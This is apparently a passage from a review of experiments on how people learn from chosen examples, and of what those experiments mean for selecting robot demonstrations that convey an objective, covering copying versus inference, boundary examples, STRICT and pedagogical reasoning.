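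### Choices that separate copying from inference

Researchers can avoid self-report by designing a task in which copying and inference lead to different choices. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) did this with slot machines in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*. Each machine paid out red, green or blue tokens, and its colours showed the odds of each. Only one token colour had value at a time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Participants watched someone who knew the valuable colour play, and occasionally played themselves. One machine was always unavailable, and which one varied. A participant who copied would choose the machine that the other player had recently picked most often, while one who inferred the valuable colour would choose the available machine most likely to pay it.

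Participants both copied the other player and made inferences. In two samples of 30 people, the other player's past actions and the inferred colour each helped to predict participants' choices. A model that shifts between copying and inference, depending on how reliable each seems at the moment, correctly predicted about 76% of choices in the first sample and 75% in the second, when tested on people whose data was not used to fit it. Copying alone predicted about 71% and 72%, and inference alone about 68% in both samples. The researchers registered their analysis before collecting the second sample, so the agreement between the samples is good evidence that people use both methods.

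People relied more on copying when the goal was harder to infer. When a machine's most likely colour came up only half the time instead of three quarters, the best choice was less obvious even to someone who knew which colour was valuable, and participants shifted towards repeating the other player's actions. This fits Lage and colleagues' results, where participants copied more in the domain where inference was harder. It also fits the general idea behind Huang's hybrid of inference and copying, although Huang takes the lower of the two predictions, while Charpentier and colleagues change the relative influence of each.

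People can also rely mainly on inference when copying would lead them to bad choices. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) had 43 people watch others play slot machines that paid out food. The participants knew each player's tastes but never saw which foods the machines delivered. One player's tastes were the opposite of their own, so copying that player would have earned them the food they liked least. A model that infers what the machines contain explained almost every participant's choices better than a copying model, even one that could reverse the player's choices when tastes differed.

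Neither experiment tests exactly what a robot's viewer has to do. The viewer can see the environment and has to work out the robot's objective. Collette and colleagues' participants had the reverse problem of working out the environment when they already knew the other player's objective. In both experiments, participants chose for themselves rather than predicting what someone else would do next. They also saw many choices in a few similar situations, which gave them far more repetition than a minimal set does.

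### Newer methods without human tests

Recent methods for choosing examples still assume one model of the viewer or the other without checking it. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) scores one kind of example set by how well a program that imitates the examples can predict unseen situations. The paper only hypothesizes that this is closer to how a person would interpret the set.

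Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein assume inference instead, in a paper on Bayesian policy summarization in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They simulate what a viewer believes about the objective after some examples, draw $N$ sample objectives $R_1, \dots, R_N$ from those beliefs, and score each action $a$ in situation $s$ by

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, R_i)},$$

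where $R^*$ is the true objective. A high score means that the robot is much more likely to take this action than the viewer expects. The robot then plans a course of behaviour with a high total score and shows it to the viewer.

Because this viewer's beliefs are graded, the method, unlike SCOT, can assign value to a repeated example. In the delivery robot case, the graded viewer uses likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, and each route counts as a single action. Example B scores 1.8 at the start, because two of the four possible mud penalties make the crossing unlikely. After the viewer has seen B and A, showing B again still scores about 1.17. A score of 1 would mean that the viewer already expects the crossing as much as they should.

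Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on a small gridworld with three goals and a simulated viewer, and found that it led the viewer closer to the true objective. They leave human studies and comparisons with existing machine teaching methods to future work.

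## Experiments on teaching people categories from few examples

The delivery robot's two mud examples can also be seen as a category problem. A map belongs to the category "crosses" if the detour is longer than 3 steps, and "goes round" if it is shorter. Examples A and B, with detours of 2 and 4 steps, lie just on either side of that threshold. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have studied how people learn such boundaries from labelled lines, drawings and photographs. Because of the labels, participants don't have to work out what a robot could have done instead, and researchers can more easily see where participants go wrong.

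### Two examples either side of a threshold

In the earlier threshold example, an ideal learner could tell where a category begins on a scale from 0 to 1 from two labelled items, one just below the threshold and one just above it. This works only if the learner knows exactly where each item lies.

Suppose a person reads every label correctly but judges positions with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, and takes the midpoint of the two items as the threshold.

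| Gap between the two items | Ideal learner's largest possible error | Chance that the person sees the items in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 24% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 49% |

If a person perceives the two items in the wrong order, the lower one seems to belong to the category and the higher one doesn't, so no threshold fits. Moving the items closer together doesn't make the person more accurate. Their estimate of the midpoint has a typical error of 0.035 whatever the gap, because the error depends only on how well they judge the two positions.

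Even if the errors are independent across showings and the person can average them out, reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take 1,250 showings of each item.

### Which examples human teachers choose

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), tested whether people choose such pairs when they teach. They asked 31 participants to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of 31 objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one. They then held up photographs for the robot, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know that.

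None of the 31 participants started teaching with an object near their own boundary between graspable and not graspable. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. Participants used about eight examples on average, although two would have been enough for an ideal learner who considered only graspability.

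Khan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the learner to make mistakes. A toothbrush and a building differ in size, colour, material and much else, so a learner may suspect that the category depends on one of those features. In their model, the learner picks at random from all the rules that fit the examples so far. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5 and the teacher shows a positive example at $a$ and a negative one at $1-a$. The learner's expected error is then

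$$R = \frac{2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + c}{2\,(2a - 1 + c)},$$

where $c$ is the total range of thresholds that still fit on the irrelevant features. A pair right at the boundary leaves almost no rules about graspability, so the learner will nearly always pick a rule about something else. A pair further apart leaves more rules about graspability, and many of these are roughly right.

With ten features, $c$ averages 3 after two examples, and the best first pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. This pair lowers the expected error only modestly, from 50% to 44%. Further examples quickly rule out the irrelevant features, so the best positive example moves to about 0.82 in the second pair, 0.70 in the third and 0.61 in the fourth. Many participants also moved inwards from the extremes.

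Examples that look redundant may therefore be necessary for a learner who considers more features than the teacher's model includes. Showing the same toothbrush and building again wouldn't help, because they would still differ in all the same ways. The viewer who suspects that the delivery robot prefers the left side of the map is also considering a feature that the teacher's model leaves out.

The model predicts that teachers will start at the boundary when the items have no irrelevant features. *Capacity, Learning, Teaching* (Zhu, 2013) reports a follow-up with plain lines in which 56% of 32 teachers started there. This supports the explanation, although Zhu gives only the percentages. Neither study tested whether anyone learned from the examples the teachers chose.

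### Near the boundary or far from it

Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), did test learners. They modelled a person who classifies a new line by comparing it with remembered ones. If $S_+$ and $S_-$ are its total similarities to the long and short examples, the model calls the line long with probability

$$\frac{(b+S_+)^\gamma}{(b+S_+)^\gamma+(b+S_-)^\gamma}.$$

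Each example's contribution to $S_+$ or $S_-$ shrinks exponentially with its distance from the new line, and $b$ stands for irrelevant memories. A low $\gamma$ describes someone who recalls only a few examples before deciding, and a high $\gamma$ describes someone who can draw on all of them. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment and got $\gamma = 4.8$. They compared this fitted model with a high-capacity learner whose $\gamma$ was ten times larger, then tested four sets of 20 lines.

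| Set | Lines it contains | Predicted error, limited recall | Predicted error, high capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | Two clumps, far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread | Evenly spaced outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clump-Near | Two clumps, close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | Random lengths, some with misleading labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

No learner could get below 21.6%, because the categories in the test overlapped.

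The researchers randomly assigned each of 600 online participants to one of the four sets. Participants saw one line at a time, guessed its category and then learned whether they were right. They then classified 60 new lines without feedback. The results matched the limited-recall model's predictions. Clump-Far and Spread worked best and did not differ significantly. Clump-Near did significantly worse than even the random sets, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a rough estimate from the reported statistics). The high-capacity model had predicted the opposite.

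This experiment is the most useful for separating the effect of repetition from the effect of small differences between examples. Clump-Near is close to an ideal learner's two-example set with each example shown about ten times, but people learned poorly from it. When shown the two lengths side by side at the end, 97% of participants picked out the longer line, which was about a fifth to a quarter longer. The difficulty came from comparing a single line with remembered ones, so a difference that people can see side by side can still be too small to learn from.

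The fitted model also gives a rough estimate of how much repetition helps, though this extrapolates well beyond the data it was fitted to. If every example has one of those two lengths, the model classifies the longest test line as "long" 52% of the time after one showing of each, 64% after ten and 71% after twenty. Even with unlimited showings, it wouldn't exceed 86%. A clearer pair would help this learner after fewer showings.

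The Spread set also contains lines near the boundary, so such examples aren't harmful in themselves, but people need clear cases as well. People learned more from the outer lines than from additional near-copies of the closest pair, even though the outer lines would be redundant for an ideal learner.

A pilot study by Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, supports the same conclusion. Thirteen people learned to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones in computer drawings that varied in three measurements. After seeing the examples closest to the boundary, they classified 53.6% of new mushrooms correctly, hardly better than guessing. After random examples, they classified 71.7% correctly ($p = 0.001$). Participants also complained that the near-boundary examples were frustrating and confusing.

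The main experiment, with 54 people and four measurements, always used 30 examples but varied which ones people saw and in what order. Everyone learned one boundary from random examples and another by one of four other methods. The best method started with easy examples, concentrated on areas where the person had made mistakes or had little practice, and marked how difficult each example was. It raised accuracy from 61% to 73% ($p = 0.007$, or about 0.03 after correcting for four comparisons). Concentrating on those areas without starting with easy examples didn't help, apparently because it led to too many hard ones. Earlier examples stayed on the screen, so forgetting can't easily explain these results. But only 11 people tried the best method, and the experiment doesn't show whether 30 examples are better than ten.

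### Set cover against a method that expects mistakes

The closest parallel to the driving experiment is the image-sorting study by Singla and colleagues. It compared a noise-free set-cover method with STRICT, their own method for a learner who changes hypotheses at random after a mistake and favours those that have fitted the examples well. STRICT adds, one at a time, the example that most increases

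$$F(A) = \sum_h \bigl(P_0(h) - Q(h \mid A)\bigr)\,\mathrm{err}(h).$$

Here $P_0(h)$ is the initial weight of hypothesis $h$, $Q(h \mid A)$ is what remains of that weight after the examples in $A$, and $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the share of images that $h$ gets wrong. An example is therefore worth more if it reduces the weight of hypotheses that get many images wrong.

The experiments set the learner's sensitivity to contradictions at $\alpha = 2$, so an example that contradicts a hypothesis held with confidence 1 removes 88% of its weight. A second such example removes 88% of the rest, so it still helps. If the confidence is only 0.1, as it might be near the boundary, one example removes 55%. The method therefore tends to start with clear examples and move on to difficult ones. For a noise-free learner, the first contradiction removes all the weight and the second adds nothing, so the rule reduces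 to set cover.

Singla and colleagues tried the methods on three tasks, with paid online workers:

| Task | Hypotheses the method considers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell two invented insects apart by head size and colour | Different ways of using, ignoring or reversing the two cues | 780 |
| Tell butterflies from moths | Rules estimated from the answers of 60 earlier workers, plus the target rule | 300 |
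| Recognise an endangered woodpecker | 339 rules about visible features such as crown colour | 520 |

Workers guessed the category of each image before seeing the answer, then took a test on new images without feedback. STRICT improved accuracy over no teaching in all three tasks ($p < 0.001$ for insects and woodpeckers, $p = 0.01$ for butterflies), and errors fell steadily as the lesson got longer.

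STRICT also had lower error rates than both set cover and random examples in every task. The $p$-values for the difference from set cover were 0.05 for insects and 0.002 for woodpeckers, and those for the difference from random examples were 0.05 and 0.07, respectively. Singla and colleagues report no significance test for butterflies, and they plot the error rates instead of printing them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

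The $p$-values come from comparing group averages at matching lesson lengths. Judging by the group sizes, there were only four lengths per task, so each test probably used four pairs of averages. Still, the study involved far more people than the driving experiment, and the difference between groups was in the same direction in all three tasks.

The comparison also holds the number of examples fixed, unlike the driving experiment. Set cover began with difficult images and, once its modelled learner had nothing left to learn, filled the rest of the lesson with random ones. The longer set-cover lessons were therefore small ideal-learner sets plus random images, and they still did worse than STRICT. But the methods differed in the difficulty, choice and order of their images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. STRICT also doesn't repeat images within a lesson, so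 the study doesn't test whether seeing the same image twice helps.

In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) point out that STRICT fixes its sequence in advance, so it can't return to what a particular person got wrong. Their method chooses each image based on the person's earlier answers. It taught people to recognise categories such as butterfly species better than the study's baselines did.

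### When people know that someone chose the examples

The ideal learner described so far uses only what each example shows. A viewer who knows that a helpful teacher picked the example can also consider why the teacher didn't pick a different one, and may then need fewer examples than the ideal learner.

Suppose the delivery robot's mud penalty is 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the teacher may show one map with a detour of 2, 4 or 6 extra steps. The viewer sees map B, where the robot crosses the mud although the detour is only 4 steps. The ideal learner can infer only that the penalty is 1 or 3, and would need a second example to decide between them. The viewer concludes from map B alone that the penalty is 3, because if it were 1, the teacher could have shown the 2-step map, where only a robot with that penalty would cross.

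Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this as a pair of linked rules. The teacher chooses data $d$ for hypothesis $h$ with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha},$$

and the learner applies Bayes' rule with $P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)$ as the likelihood. Here a large $\alpha$ means that the teacher nearly always picks the best example. Shafto and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, a teacher who only leans towards good ones. At that setting, the viewer's belief in a penalty of 3 after seeing B would be 0.69, compared with the ideal learner's 0.5.

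In their first experiment, 73 students learned about hidden rectangles, and 18 of them taught first. These teachers strongly favoured the corners when marking points inside a rectangle, and nearly always chose points close to the edge when marking points outside it. Students drew rectangles with two inside points near the corners if they believed a teacher had picked the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves. Goldman and Kearns needed six points to identify a rectangle for every consistent learner, but two opposite corners are enough for a learner who assumes that the teacher marks corners. This assumption is the kind of shared code that Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude, but people seem to adopt it without agreeing on it beforehand.

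The second experiment is a cleaner test of what people infer, because it separated the source of the examples from what people heard about it. Eighty-four people saw three lines from a category. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the lines drew narrower conclusions about the category, whether or not one had ($p < 0.005$). But narrower conclusions aren't necessarily more accurate, and neither experiment measured whether people who knew about the teacher needed fewer examples to get the right answer.

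In the third experiment, with 86 students, participants had to convey which of three variables caused the others by switching variables on. When one variable caused both of the others, the model predicted that teachers would most often switch it on twice, and participants' choices closely matched the model's predictions ($r = 0.97$). Learners favoured the correct structure if they thought a teacher had done this, but not if they thought someone had been exploring. A viewer can therefore infer from a repeated example that the teacher had nothing better to show. SCOT's sets can't convey this because they never repeat an example.

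These inferences can also mislead learners. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that teaching helps children learn the target material quickly but limits the range of hypotheses they consider. Similarly, if a viewer believes that someone chose examples to teach a car's driving style, and none shows the car merging behind another, the viewer may conclude that it never does. The more the viewer trusts the teacher, the more the missing example could mislead them. Huang and colleagues' participants made roughly this mistake, although the study doesn't show that they reasoned this way.

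*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory from labelled examples to behaviour. In one experiment, 58 people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or dangerous. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show another person which colours were safe. The second group detoured over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group.

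A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program recovered the tile values better from the showing routes, even though it wasn't designed to account for teaching. Ho and colleagues didn't test human learners. Steps also carried no penalty in their task, so detours didn't lower the score. The delivery robot loses a point with each step, so if it walked in circles to demonstrate something, an ideal learner who assumed optimal behaviour would rule out the true objective.

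These experiments support using small sets like those people choose for each other, which only sometimes resemble the sets for an ideal learner. In the rectangle task, people placed points close to the edge, where they could see exactly which side each point was on. But in a 1997 experiment that Shafto and colleagues discuss, the semicircles were hard to tell apart, and teachers avoided the boundary. The model reproduced this when the learner's perception was noisy. Set cover doesn't make that adjustment. It also assumes that viewers ignore how the examples were chosen, so it can't prevent them from reading too much into an omission.

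### From labelled pictures to trajectories

Examples near a boundary teach people poorly without clearer ones, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to robots. Lee and colleagues' first experiment hinted at the same pattern. People scored slightly lower with SCOT's examples than with less informative ones, but the difference was not significant. Their later work found that surprising examples could improve answers on hard tests. A good set for a robot probably also includes both clear examples and examples near the boundary.

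Clear examples alone may not be enough. Patil and colleagues placed their lines symmetrically around the boundary, so learners could find it by guessing halfway between the two groups. The delivery robot's teacher could similarly show detours of 0 and 6 extra steps. A viewer who guesses halfway gets the right switching point of 3, but penalties of 1, 3 and 5 all fit the examples. Most robots also have several features to trade off, so there may be no obvious halfway point.

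A robot's trajectory is harder to interpret than a labelled picture. The label "moth" gives the learner the answer, but to learn from a detour round mud, a viewer must notice the mud, think of the direct route and compare the penalties. Labels remove these sources of error, so category experiments probably understate how often people misread a robot. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) likewise cautions that human teaching and learning are more likely to be mismatched in complex settings such as sequential decisions.

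The category studies by Patil and colleagues, Basu and Christensen, and Singla and colleagues also had participants guess each label before they saw the answer. This corrected their mistakes as they went, much like the tests in closed-loop teaching. A fixed set of robot examples doesn't give people this practice, so people who only watch a robot may do worse with the same number of examples.

None of these studies varied repetition alone, and no newer experiment appears to have done so. Patil and colleagues' task would suit such an experiment. One group could see the two lines nearest the boundary once each, and another could see them ten times each. Two more groups could do the same with two lines further from the boundary. The delivery robot's four examples would allow the same comparison with trajectories.
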